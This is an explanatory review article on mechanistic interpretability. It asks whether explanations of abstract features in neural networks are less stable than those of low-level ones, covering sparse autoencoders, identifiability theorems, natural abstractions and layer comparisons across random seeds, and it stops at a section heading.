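# Are explanations of abstract internal features less stable than explanations of low-level ones?

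## What it means for the explanation of a feature to be stable

Mechanistic interpretability is AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by examining the computation inside it. Much of this work consists of finding features, which are properties of the input that the network represents in its internal numbers, and describing them in words. In a network that classifies images, a feature may be an edge at a certain angle or the presence of a dog. In a language model, which predicts the next piece of a text, it may be a word ending, a legal topic or the falsehood of a statement.

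A description of a feature is useful only if it stays the same after changes that should not matter, such as retraining the network from different random starting weights or running the same analysis tool again. If a different set of features comes out, it is doubtful whether the original set belonged to the network or only to one run of the procedure. This doubt matters most for abstract features, because those are often the ones people want. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists hidden intentions such as deception among the things that most require looking inside a model. A "deception" feature that appeared in one run but not the next would be a poor basis for trusting the model.

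### Layers, activations and features

A network computes in steps called layers, each of which transforms a list of numbers and passes the result on. A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and then computes a separate list, called the activation, for every token at every layer. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use because it takes little computing power to study, has 12 layers, and each activation has 768 numbers.

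Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each layer adds its output to the list it received. The activation at layer 7 is therefore the token's initial list plus everything the layers up to that point have added. The additions come from attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and from the multi-layer perceptron, which reworks one token's list at a time. So whatever the model represents about the wider text has to arrive through attention, and there has been little opportunity for that in the first layers.

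Some neurons respond to a single feature, with an activation that is large whenever, say, the word "blue" occurs and near zero otherwise. Many others are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several things with no visible connection. The usual explanation is superposition, meaning that the network represents more features than it has neurons. A plane has room for only two directions at right angles to each other, but a space of several hundred dimensions has room for an enormous number of directions that are *almost* at right angles. A network can give each feature its own direction in such a space, with some interference between features, and every neuron then takes part in many features. Superposition remains a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues stress, since neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

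For this reason, researchers usually model a feature as a direction in the space of activations. The feature's strength on a token is how far the token's activation extends along that direction, and the whole activation is roughly the sum of the feature directions, each multiplied by its strength. This model is also an approximation, because some features turn out to need several dimensions or a curved surface. It is safer to claim that a network represents some features as directions than that it represents all of them this way.

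### The sparse autoencoder

Nobody knows the directions in advance. The most common tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rewrite the activations of the first as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each unit of the SAE is a latent, with a direction that it adds and a strength with which it fires, and all the latents together form the dictionary. Two equations describe it. For an activation h,

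z = σ(Eh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

In the upper equation the encoder, a matrix E with offsets b, turns the activation into a list z of strengths, one for each latent. The function σ sets negative results to zero, so that a latent either fires with positive strength or not at all. In the lower equation the decoder rebuilds the activation: each column of the matrix D is the direction of one latent, and ĥ is the sum of these directions weighted by their strengths, plus a fixed offset c. Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise the loss

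L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

The squared distance between the original and the copy keeps the copy accurate. The other term, with a weight α that the researcher chooses, penalizes firing and so keeps most latents inactive. Designers usually fix the length of every direction at 1, because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty without becoming sparser, by shrinking all the strengths and lengthening the directions to compensate. A popular variant drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) used this variant for their main experiments on GPT-2 in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, with a dictionary of 16,384 latents, of which 64 could fire on any one token.

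A toy case makes the arithmetic plain. Take an activation of only two numbers, h = (5, 4), and ignore the offset. The dictionary contains latent A with the direction (0.6, 0.8) and latent B with the direction (1, 0). If A fires with strength 5, B with strength 2 and nothing else fires, the decoder returns

5 × (0.6, 0.8) + 2 × (1, 0) = (3, 4) + (2, 0) = (5, 4)

The copy is exact and the penalty is 7α. But another dictionary does just as well. With latent C at (0.8, 0.6) and latent D at (0, 1),

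6.25 × (0.8, 0.6) + 0.25 × (0, 1) = (5, 3.75) + (0, 0.25) = (5, 4)

and the penalty is 6.5α. On this one activation the dictionary with C and D wins narrowly. Over millions of activations the balance could tip either way, and where two dictionaries come out nearly level, the SAE's random starting weights may decide which of them training arrives at.

In a real SAE, several latents can fire on a single token. In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) used a public viewer to look up the token "growing" from the opening of *Moby-Dick* in an early SAE with 4,096 latents, trained on a one-layer language model. Four latents fired noticeably. One, for "grow" and its forms, reached about 45 percent of its maximum. The others were much weaker: one for words that tend to precede "me" or "myself" (15 percent), one for the ending "-ing" (12 percent) and one for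 verbs related to the body (8 percent). Grindrod chose this example because it is unusually clean. On most tokens more latents fire, and some are hard to connect with the word at all.

### Three things that can be stable or not

When someone calls an explanation stable, the word may apply to any of three objects.

The broadest is the *representation as a whole*, meaning everything the activations carry, however one divides it up. In the toy case it is the pair (5, 4), which is the same whichever dictionary describes it. Research distinguished the representation from the features within it before SAEs existed. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four copies of an image classifier on the same pictures from different random starting weights. The copies were almost equally accurate, between 58.65 and 58.84 percent. Many units had a close counterpart in the other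 copies, but others had none. Groups of units tended to cover the same small region of activation space in each copy, but the individual units that spanned the region differed. The paper gives an example of how this could happen, in which one network covers human faces with six units and another with five. If the units are matched one to one, the sixth is paired with something almost unrelated, although both networks represent faces equally well.

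That pairing fails at the level of the division into features. For an SAE, the division is the dictionary, and the test is whether another dictionary contains a latent that points in nearly the same direction. Gerasimov and colleagues found that in GPT-2, much as in the image classifiers, the latents that don't reappear when one retrains the SAE still lie, taken together, in a region that does reappear.

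The last thing that can vary is the label, the short description attached to a latent. A language model usually writes it after reading the passages on which the latent fires most strongly, and researchers often then test whether a model can use the label to predict firing on new passages. Labels can vary even when the latent doesn't change. For the weakest of the four latents on "growing", the machine-written label describes physical actions involving force or effort. Grindrod read the strongest examples, which include knees flexing and nostrils flaring, and concluded that the latent responds to verbs that take a part of the body. Labels can also seem good when there is little to describe. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the labels could score well on the prediction test, even though few of the latents recurred from one SAE to the next. A convincing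 label is therefore weak evidence that the latent is stable.

Researchers test these objects against different changes, and a result for one change does not carry over to another.

| What changes | What stays the same | What may come out differently |
|---|---|---|
| Network seed (the number that fixes the network's random starting weights) | Architecture and training data | Representation, division, labels |
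| Architecture or model family | The general task, sometimes the data | Representation, division, labels |
| SAE seed | The network, its activations, the SAE's design | Division, labels |
| Dictionary size | The network and its activations | Division (one broad latent may give way to several narrow ones), labels |
| Data | The network, sometimes the SAE as well | Division if the SAE is retrained; otherwise when latents fire and how they are labelled |
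| Labelling model | The network and the SAE | Labels only |

A feature's label depends on how the representation is divided into features, and that division depends on the representation itself. Retraining the network can therefore change all three, while swapping the labelling model reveals nothing about the network. The SAE's training recipe is also a variable, though it is easy to overlook. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared latents for the same token under two recipes on the same networks. Deleting the latent disturbed the later layers more under one recipe than under the other. So even when two dictionaries both contain a feature, they may lead to different conclusions about what it does.

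### Three senses of "abstract"

"Abstract" also needs a careful definition. Many studies use it to mean *deep in the network*. This is reasonable because in image classifiers the early layers detect edges and the later ones respond to increasingly complex patterns. Depth is also convenient, since every layer has a number and researchers don't have to judge how abstract each feature is.

A feature can also be abstract in that it *depends on wide context*. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (Lin, Sondhi and Qi, 2026) measures how widely the influence on a latent is spread over the tokens before it. Its examples include a latent for the name "Robert", which needs one token, and a latent for a hesitant, hedging tone, which needs a stretch of text. Both are in layer 12 of the 26 in Google's Gemma-2-2B, so depth doesn't explain the difference. Across the model, the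 average spread increases through the first half of the layers and then levels off.

Finally, a feature may count as abstract because its *label names a meaning* rather than a surface pattern. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) tests for this by having a language model read ten passages on which a latent fires strongly. The latent counts as high-level if a single concept best explains at least six of them and no surface rule, such as an exact word, fixed phrase or punctuation mark, would be enough on its own.

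These senses often go together, but they can differ for latents that are labeled as word fragments. Gerasimov and colleagues found latents in layer 7 of GPT-2, past the middle of the network, including one labeled as the letters "Tor" at the start of a word and another as "wr" in the same position. These latents are fairly abstract by depth, but their labels are about as concrete as a feature of text can be, and neither label requires context beyond the word itself.

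Cho and colleagues found between 51 and 157 latents tied to a single token in every one of the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, so such latents are not peculiar to the middle layers. Deleting one near the end of the network lowers the model's score for that token, on average by about 13 times as much as deleting one in the earliest quarter. This makes sense, because the last layers prepare the choice of the next token, and a token is a piece of spelling. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) found that 76 percent of the latents in layer 8 of GPT-2 could each be activated by a single token with no other text. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports that latents specific to Russian still respond to parts of words in layers 13 to 15, the deepest it describes, although by then they combine this with content.

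A label can also sound more abstract than the feature it describes. In a random sample of labels from Gemma-2-2B, Grindrod lists "references to roofs or roofing materials" and "references to air conditioning systems" from layer 0, the first layer. Features this early in the network are more likely to be responses to the words "roof" and "air conditioning", which a labelling model has described as topics. Lin and colleagues make the same point with two imagined latents, both labelled "beauty". One fires on the word, and the other fires when a passage describes a beautiful scene without using it.

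### Two rival expectations

Explanations may become less stable as features become more abstract, because abstract content can be divided in more ways. The letters "Tor" either start a word or do not, whereas medical writing can be divided by disease, by treatment or by whether it addresses doctors or patients, and each scheme covers the same texts without obvious loss. If the data do not favour one scheme, small accidents of training will determine which one results. Barez and colleagues warn that although researchers have found a direction that switches refusal (a model's tendency to decline a request) on and off, this does not show that the direction is the only or complete way the model represents refusing. The survey also notes that when the directions in a dictionary lie close together, several sparse combinations can produce the same activation. Directions for related concepts plausibly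 lie this close. On this view, the representation may stay the same from run to run while the way it is divided, and therefore labelled, changes.

The opposite prediction is that abstract features should recur more across networks, because abstraction removes incidental detail. To recognise a dog in any pose, a network has to discard the pose, the lighting and the background, and to register that a text is about medicine, it has to discard the particular wording. What is left is what the task requires, which is the same for every network that learns it. This is the intuition behind universality, the claim that different networks learn the same features. The strongest form of that claim, the Platonic representation hypothesis, is that independently trained models approach a single canonical representation. Barez and colleagues consider the evidence better for shared patterns of computation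 than for shared representations. On the universality view, surface features depend more on accidental differences between networks. Two language models may split text into different tokens, so that a latent for "Tor" in one has no counterpart in the other, while both still need to tell a medical text from a legal one. The argument applies most directly to the representation as a whole, and it extends to single latents only if the shared content also has natural divisions that every dictionary would follow.

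## When theory allows only one description

Whether abstract content has natural divisions is partly a mathematical question. A description is identifiable if the data and the chosen criteria leave only one answer. In practice, the answer is only ever unique "up to" changes that people agree to ignore. Uniqueness up to reordering is as good as uniqueness, because two runs of an SAE that return the same latents in a different order have given the same answer. Uniqueness up to rotation is weaker, because it fixes the distances between activations but leaves open which directions carry the features. Uniqueness up to any invertible linear map is weaker still, because the map may also stretch and skew the space. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, can still get the same results from two representations related in this way.

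*Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two properties that are often given the same name. A representation is *statistically* identifiable if every training run that reaches the lowest possible loss produces the same representation, apart from the permitted changes. It is *structurally* identifiable if it also matches the factors that produced the data. Stability requires only statistical identifiability, since a procedure can return the same wrong features every time.

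### The same plane, turned by 45 degrees

Take two features with perpendicular directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Turning both by 45 degrees gives the pair (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71). With the original pair, the activation (3, 1) is

3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (3, 1)

With the turned pair it is, apart from rounding,

1.41 × (0.71, −0.71) + 2.83 × (0.71, 0.71) = (1, −1) + (2, 2) = (3, 1)

The same holds for every other point in the plane if strengths can be negative, so both pairs reconstruct everything without error. But no direction in one pair has a cosine above 0.71 with any direction in the other. Someone comparing the two dictionaries latent by latent would find no close match for either feature.

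Sparsity is meant to break this tie, but the result depends on which features occur together in the data. If the two features usually occur one at a time, a typical activation is (3, 0). The original pair needs a total strength of 3 to rebuild it and the turned pair needs 2.12 + 2.12 = 4.24, so the penalty on firing is lower for the original. If the features always occur together and equally strongly, a typical activation is (2, 2). The original pair then needs a total strength of 4 and the turned pair needs only 2.83, so the SAE will learn a single latent for the combination. If the activations form a round cloud, in which no direction is more common than another, the average penalty is the same at every angle and sparsity does not break the tie.

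### What sparsity guarantees

In larger dictionaries, uniqueness depends on whether directions can cancel each other out. If two different lists of strengths, each with at most m active latents, rebuild the same activation, subtracting one from the other leaves a combination of at most 2m directions that adds up to zero. The *spark* of a dictionary is the smallest number of its directions that can cancel in this way, so two such lists cannot exist if the spark is greater than 2m. Any three directions in a plane can cancel, so the activation (5, 4) could have more than one description in a dictionary that contained all four latents from the earlier toy case, A to D.

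The condition is much easier to meet with 768 dimensions. For 64 active latents, it requires that no 128 directions cancel exactly, which is true of almost any dictionary chosen at random. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) reports a proof that an SAE also meets the condition if it keeps exactly k latents active and reconstructs perfectly, so its features are unique up to order and scale. But no SAE reconstructs a language model's activations perfectly, and once some error is acceptable, directions that *nearly* cancel are enough to produce more than one description.

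*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation of noisy signals* (2016) proves that, even with noisy data, a sparse dictionary is typically unique up to relabelling and rescaling, if the dictionary is not too large and the examples combine its directions in enough different ways. One motive for the work was that a low-level feature, the Gabor wavelet (a small striped patch that responds to edges), appears in the dictionaries that different algorithms learn from different collections of natural images.

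Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove a version for SAEs. Two SAEs trained separately on the same activations will nearly agree in their directions and strengths, up to order and sign, if both reconstruct closely and the following conditions hold:

- If one pools the latents that fire on any two activations, their directions are close to perpendicular.
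- Each latent fires in varied company, so that no two always fire together.
- Within each combination of latents, the strengths vary over a wide enough range.

The disagreement shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does. The same paper also shows that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the activations equally well while making different latents fire. So even if retraining returned exactly the same directions, a latent could fire on different passages and get a different label.

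The guarantee worked well on artificial data. When activations were built from 4,096 known random directions, matched latents from different runs of the standard SAE had an average cosine similarity of 0.606, and Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello's most elaborate redesign raised it to 0.999. On activations from Pythia-160M, a small open language model, the same redesign lowered the similarity from 0.813 to 0.797, although it reconstructed the activations more accurately. They suspect that training stops short of the best solution. Another possibility is that real activations violate the guarantee's conditions.

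The theorem's conditions do not mention abstractness, but abstract features may be less likely to meet the one that requires features to occur in varied combinations. A word fragment appears in texts of every kind, while medical subject matter, technical vocabulary and an impersonal tone tend to occur together. If two of them always did, no amount of data would be enough to tell where one latent should end and the next begin. The idea that abstract features cluster more than surface features is a guess about language, and the theorem does not depend on it.

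### Counting the explanations of a small network

Explanations of a whole computation raise the same problem, and researchers can count the alternatives in a very small network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. An explanation had to identify the circuit that performs the computation, meaning a subset of the neurons and connections, and assign a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to each neuron in it. Such gates can be combined in more than one way to compute "exclusive or". For example, "either input, but not both" gives the same results as "the left without the right, or the right without the left".

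Méloux and colleagues first ran each possible circuit as a separate network and kept the 85 that made no errors. They then searched each of these for consistent interpretations. An interpretation is consistent if translating a neuron's activation into 0 or 1 always gives the same result as applying its gate to the translated values of the neurons that feed it. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in all.

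They also searched in the other order, starting from a candidate algorithm and looking for neurons that carry its intermediate values. They tested each placement of these values by overwriting the chosen neurons with their activations from another input and checking that the output changed exactly as the algorithm predicts. They tried only two algorithms but found 159 placements that passed perfectly, including at least one for each algorithm.

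As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. This is an undercount, because the search covered only the sparser circuits. No network had exactly one explanation. Training a network on more logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to four gates, but adding more made no clear difference. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

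These are toy networks. Méloux and colleagues accept that language models may differ, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why. They also point out that an explanation can be useful for prediction or control without being the only one. As for abstractness, the inputs and the output have fixed meanings, so only the neurons between them can be interpreted in different ways. A neuron's interpretation depends on the gates already assigned to the neurons before it, so the choices multiply from layer to layer. This is a reason to expect ambiguity in the middle of a network, but does not imply that ambiguity keeps rising towards the output.

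### Explanations as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats all of this as a statistical problem. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent responses to emotion because they had not corrected for the number of tests they ran. The paper reproduces the effect in an untrained language model, a version of BERT with random weights. A probe on its activations could still predict to some extent whether a film review was favourable.

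The paper proposes treating an explanation as an estimate, which requires stating three choices: which questions about the network the explanation should answer, what forms it may take, and how to measure its errors. The task is identifiable if exactly one admissible explanation has the lowest error, ignoring differences accepted in advance. In the example of the turned plane, the only question is what the activation was and the admissible explanations are pairs of perpendicular directions, so every angle gives the same error, and collecting more activations does not change this. When explanations tie for the lowest error, the paper recommends reporting all of them, because choosing one would be arbitrary.

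Ties between explanations have two sources. With probes and SAEs, the usual source is underspecification, where many descriptions fit the same observations. The remedy is to restrict the form a description can take, as a sparsity constraint does. With methods that intervene on the network, the source is more often overdetermination, where the network itself contains several pathways that could each produce the behaviour alone. The remedy is then to run more discriminating tests, usually more targeted interventions. Preferring simple explanations only sometimes breaks a tie, because two explanations may be mirror images of each other and equally simple.

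The framework applies to both abstract and low-level features, but it suggests how a difference could arise. If a latent seems to mean "Tor" at the start of a word, a few well-chosen test words will rule out most other descriptions. If it seems to mean deception, the test passages may fit "false statement", "acting a part" and "withholding something" equally well, much as several combinations of beliefs and preferences can explain the same behaviour. Better test passages could rule out some of these descriptions, so the ambiguity may come from the evaluation as much as from the feature.

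### Concepts that fill a curve or a surface

Some concepts do not fit into a single direction. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B for concepts whose values shade into each other. They found that such concepts can form curved shapes, called manifolds. The activations for days of the week form a ring, and those for colours lie on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue changing around the bowl. The shapes also affect what the model does. When the researchers gradually moved an activation from the centre of the "Wednesday" points to the centre of the "Thursday" points, the model's predictions also changed gradually.

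A flat ring lies in a plane, so two directions are enough to describe it, and any rotation of that pair works equally well. An SAE can also use more than two latents, each covering one arc of the ring. For the days of the week, the gaps between the points suggest seven arcs, but hue has no gaps, and nothing in the data determines where an arc should begin. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that one reason dictionaries change from run to run is that the runs find different but equally valid descriptions of the same shape.

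They also prove when an SAE can recover the shape as a whole. The shape has to lie in a flat region of k dimensions, and the dictionary has to contain k latents that together span exactly that region. To limit overlap, the cosine between any two directions in the dictionary has to stay below 1/(2k − 1), which is 1/3 for a plane and 1/5 for three dimensions. If the reconstruction error is also small, an ideal encoder can rebuild every point of the shape from those k latents. The theorem doesn't specify which k directions span the region, so two dictionaries could both meet its conditions and share no latent.

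The SAEs the researchers trained on Llama did not reach this ideal. Across five designs, the SAEs on average spread a concept over many more latents than its region has dimensions, and these latents partly overlapped. In the case of calendar years, some latents fired on years with the same last digit, which is a matter of how the year is written, while others tracked the decade, which is a matter of when it was.

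This argument depends on whether a concept is continuous or discrete, which is not quite the same as whether it is abstract or low-level. In vision, it applies to both abstract and low-level features, because even a low-level feature such as the angle of an edge can be as continuous as colour. In a language model, the lowest-level features are tokens, which are discrete by construction, while abstract concepts such as political leaning and scientific uncertainty, whose shapes Bhalla and colleagues also recovered from groups of latents, are matters of degree. For language, then, the geometry gives a reason to expect that latents for abstract concepts will recur less often than those for tokens, even where the region that the abstract latents cover together stays the same.

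### Hard tasks and matching neurons

Other theorems limit how much two networks can differ. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) starts from the idea that the harder a task is, the fewer networks of a given size can solve it, and the more alike those networks must be. Two networks are weakly aligned at a layer if a linear map plus an offset turns one network's activations into the other's. They are strongly aligned if their neurons can be paired so that each is a multiple of its partner. For example, if two networks are strongly aligned and one network's activations are then rotated by 45 degrees in a plane, the networks are only weakly aligned.

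Their first theorem uses the nonlinear step between layers to rule out such rotations. A common version of this step sets every neuron's negative values to zero. On the plane in the earlier example, this creates a crease along each of the two lines where a coordinate equals zero. In a network whose directions are turned by 45 degrees, the creases run along the diagonals, and no linear map applied afterwards can move them. If two networks agree linearly both before and after the step, their creases must therefore coincide, so their neurons match.

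The theorem requires weak alignment at two neighbouring layers. It also counts only neurons that the task really uses, meaning that their input crosses zero on the task's data and the next layer reads the result. The share of matching neurons is then at least

m / d

where d is the number of neurons in the layer and m is the smallest number that the task forces the layer to use. If a task cannot do without 60 of a layer's 100 neurons, at least 60 percent must match.

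A further theorem starts from agreement at the output alone and works backwards through the network. It needs both networks to be minimal, which means that no layer contains redundant units, and it excludes a set of exceptional weights that has zero volume. When the outputs agree only approximately, with error e, there is an extra condition that no layer flattens any direction completely. The share of neurons that match to a chosen accuracy θ is then at least

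1 − e² × (L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ)² / ((1 − θ)² × d)

with one factor L for each of the n layers between the one in question and the output. Each L limits how much a layer can magnify a mismatch as one traces it backwards. If every L is 2, the allowance for mismatch grows fourfold with each layer further from the output.

Where the factors exceed 1, the guarantee is therefore tightest in the deepest layers, which is the opposite of what one would expect if abstract features were less stable. But a looser guarantee for the early layers does not mean that they differ more. The proof uses only the shared output, and the early layers of two networks are also close to a shared input.

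Two things limit what the theory implies for SAEs. First, Yamins and Nayebi find strong alignment inside a transformer's attention and multi-layer-perceptron branches, but they can show only weak alignment for the running total that passes from layer to layer, which is what SAEs most often decompose. Second, matching neurons need not be interpretable, because the partner of a polysemantic neuron will respond to the same mixture. Yamins and Nayebi also leave open whether trained networks are close to minimal and whether training avoids the exceptional weights. Méloux and colleagues find that extra tasks reduce the number of explanations, which is consistent with the theory, but their finding concerns rival explanations of one network, not differences between two.

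### What the output determines about earlier layers

Nelson, Fumero and colleagues reach a conclusion about whole representations without assuming that networks are minimal. They build on an earlier result for models that predict the next token. Given unlimited data, perfect training and a flexible enough architecture, the last representation before the output is the same in every run up to an invertible linear map. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues extend this kind of guarantee to earlier layers. They assume that the network's outputs are identifiable and that, locally, the layers after the one in question never stretch or shrink distances by more than a factor of 1 + L. Two runs then agree at that layer up to a rotation, reflection or shift, with an error of at most a constant times

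√(2L + L²)

If the later layers preserve distances exactly, L is 0 and so is the error. The root is 0.46 for L = 0.1 and 1.73 for L = 1. Earlier layers have more computation after them that can distort distances. Ten layers that each stretch distances by at most 10 percent can together stretch them by a factor of 2.6. Here too, the guarantee tends to be tighter near the output, but it is only an upper limit on the difference.

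To remove the remaining rotation, the researchers use independent component analysis (ICA), which searches for directions along which the strengths vary independently. ICA fails on a round cloud for the same reason that sparsity does. A further theorem shows that the resulting directions are the true factors behind the data if those factors are independent and do not follow a bell curve, the process that turns them into data nearly preserves distances, and the network reconstructs its input perfectly. Independence is a strong assumption for the features of a text, because subject, vocabulary and tone vary together.

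The researchers compared two Pythia-160M models from separate training runs. Matching the coordinates one by one left an average error of 0.219 times the diameter of the representation space. The best rotation (with rescaling) reduced the error to 0.150, and the best linear map reduced it to 0.131. Without using information about which activations corresponded, ICA reduced it to 0.202, a quarter of the improvement from rotation. For a pair of ResNet-18 image classifiers, ICA achieved 40 percent of the improvement from rotation. So the models' representations match more closely as wholes than along the directions that ICA found.

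### The natural abstraction hypothesis

None of the theorems so far is about abstractness, but John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has hypothesized that abstract concepts are the ones that recur. According to *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, the information that matters far away from a system is, in most cases, much simpler than the system itself. For example, the positions of individual molecules in a gas don't affect distant objects, but its temperature may well affect them. These simple summaries are the high-level concepts that people use, so the hypothesis predicts that a wide variety of minds, human or artificial, will learn approximately the same ones.

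*Natural Abstractions*, a summary and critique of this research programme by Chan, Lang and Jenner, distinguishes the hypothesis from a particular mathematical account of natural abstractions as information that many parts of a system carry redundantly. That account could be wrong even if minds do converge.

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two ideal reasoners, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about two parts of the world but may explain them with different hidden variables. Each reasoner's variable must satisfy *mediation*, which means that once its value is known, neither part gives any further information about the other. The paper proves that Alice's variable is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whatever variable Bob has chosen, exactly when hers also satisfies *redundancy*, which means that either part alone is enough to determine it. The paper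 calls a variable with both properties a natural latent. "Latent" here means any hidden variable in a model of the world, not a unit of an SAE.

The proof starts from the fact that only Bob's variable connects the two parts, so it must determine anything that can be learned from each part separately. Conversely, Bob could use the complete state of one part as his variable, since this trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's variable must then be computable from that part alone, and by the same argument from the other part alone. The result also holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

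The unknown bias of a die rolled 1,000 times has both properties. The first 500 rolls and the last 500 give nearly the same estimate of the bias, and for someone who already knows the bias, seeing one half doesn't help predict the other. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium works the same way for parts of the gas that are far enough apart. But many systems have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if some quantity takes the same value when computed from either part of the system, and the parts are independent once that quantity is known.

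In text, these conditions separate abstract features from low-level ones. Either half of a medical article usually reveals that its topic is medicine, so the topic comes close to satisfying redundancy. A single occurrence of "Tor" is in only one half, so the theorem guarantees nothing about it. Mediation is harder to satisfy, because the two halves share much more than a topic, including the patient, the author's habits and the language. The natural latent, if there is one, would be everything the halves have in common, and the theorem gives no way to divide this into separate concepts.

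A concept can also be a function of Bob's variables without being one of them. If Bob splits medicine into diseases, drugs and hospitals, Alice's single concept of medicine could be fully recoverable from his variables but match none of them.

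## Comparing layers of networks trained from different random seeds

The theorems describe ideal networks and don't establish how similar real ones are. To measure this, researchers train one architecture several times on the same data, changing only the seed, and compare the resulting networks layer by layer. In image classifiers, the earliest layers are the most similar across seeds, and deeper layers are less similar. This is the strongest evidence that abstract representations are less stable than low-level ones, but the comparisons are of whole layers and their neurons, not SAE latents or labels, and they use depth as a proxy for abstractness.

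### Measures from permissive to strict

Any measure of similarity has to ignore some differences, such as the order of the neurons, and which ones it ignores determines what counts as similar. *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* (Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla, 2025) uses three measures. Let x be an image's activation in one copy of the network and y its activation in the other. Each measure finds the matrix M that brings My as close as possible to x over many images, then computes the correlation between My and x on held-out images. The measures differ in which matrices they allow.

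| Measure | What M may do | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Rotate, stretch and skew | One copy's activations predict the other's |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | Rotate and reflect | The activations form a cloud of the same shape in both copies |
| Permutation | Reorder the neurons | The neurons pair off one to one |

When two layers have different numbers of neurons, *soft matching* replaces the permutation and lets each neuron divide its weight among several partners. In Yamins and Nayebi's terms, linear regression tests for weak alignment and the permutation score tests for strong alignment. Suppose a layer has two neurons whose activations form a round cloud, and the same layer in the other network has that cloud rotated by 45 degrees. Linear regression and Procrustes give a perfect score of 1, but the permutation score is 0.71.

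Centred kernel alignment (CKA) needs no such matrix. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it as a way to compare networks. Write each copy's activations as a table, X or Y, with one row per image and one column per neuron, and subtract the mean from every column. Then

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ stands for the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The numerator has a second reading. For every pair of images, take the dot product of their activations in one copy, multiply it by the dot product in the other, and add up the results. CKA is therefore high when the images that lie close together in one copy also lie close together in the other.

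CKA ignores rotations, reflections, reordering and a uniform change of scale, but it does register stretching. Suppose four images have the activations (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) in one copy, and the other copy triples the second number. Linear regression undoes the stretch and gives a score of 1, while

CKA = (4 + 36) / (√8 × √328) = 40 / 51.2 = 0.78

Kornblith and colleagues had a practical reason for using a similarity measure that accounts for stretching. If a layer has at least as many neurons as there are test images, an invertible linear map can usually turn its activations into those of any other such layer. A measure unaffected by all these maps cannot distinguish the layers. They also observed that the directions in which activations vary most are similar across seeds, and a measure unaffected by stretching gives these directions no more weight than those in which activations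 vary least.

### Early comparisons of image classifiers

Li and colleagues compared four networks in 2015, each with five convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position of the image. Neurons from different networks paired best in the first of these layers, worst in the fourth, and better again in the fifth, so agreement did not fall steadily with depth. Within a layer, the correlations between paired neurons ranged from near 1 to about 0.3.

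Two years later, Raghu and colleagues used a method called SVCCA to follow networks through training and found that the lower layers converge first, as Kapoor and colleagues recount. SVCCA keeps the directions in which each layer varies most, then finds the combinations of those directions that correlate best between two layers.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, compared layers in two copies of a network trained from different random seeds and found much less similarity than researchers generally expected. They started with all the neurons of a layer in both copies and removed every neuron whose activations they could not rebuild, within a set error, as a weighted sum of the other copy's remaining neurons, repeating this until there were no more to remove. Few neurons remained in most convolutional layers, and almost none did in deep networks.

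More neurons matched between the networks near the input and near the output than in the middle layers, and Wang and colleagues explained the two ends separately. Near the input, both networks receive the same images through small filters with few parameters, which limits how much they can differ. Near the output, two accurate networks have to agree because they give the same answers. Consistent with this, the agreement near the output was missing in a network with relatively low accuracy. Wang and colleagues left open whether the middle layers really differ so much or their measure was wrong.

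Kornblith and colleagues thought the measures were at least partly responsible. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and tested how often each measure correctly matched a layer in one copy to the corresponding layer in another. CKA was correct 99.3 percent of the time, linear regression 45.4 percent, and SVCCA at most 15.1 percent.

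They then compared these networks with others trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. The early layers were similar across the two data sets, but the later layers were not. Changing the data set also changed the task, and later layers are shaped by the classes a network has to distinguish. The difference between the later layers is therefore little evidence of whether abstract features recur when the task stays the same.

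### The fall with depth in ResNet and VGG networks

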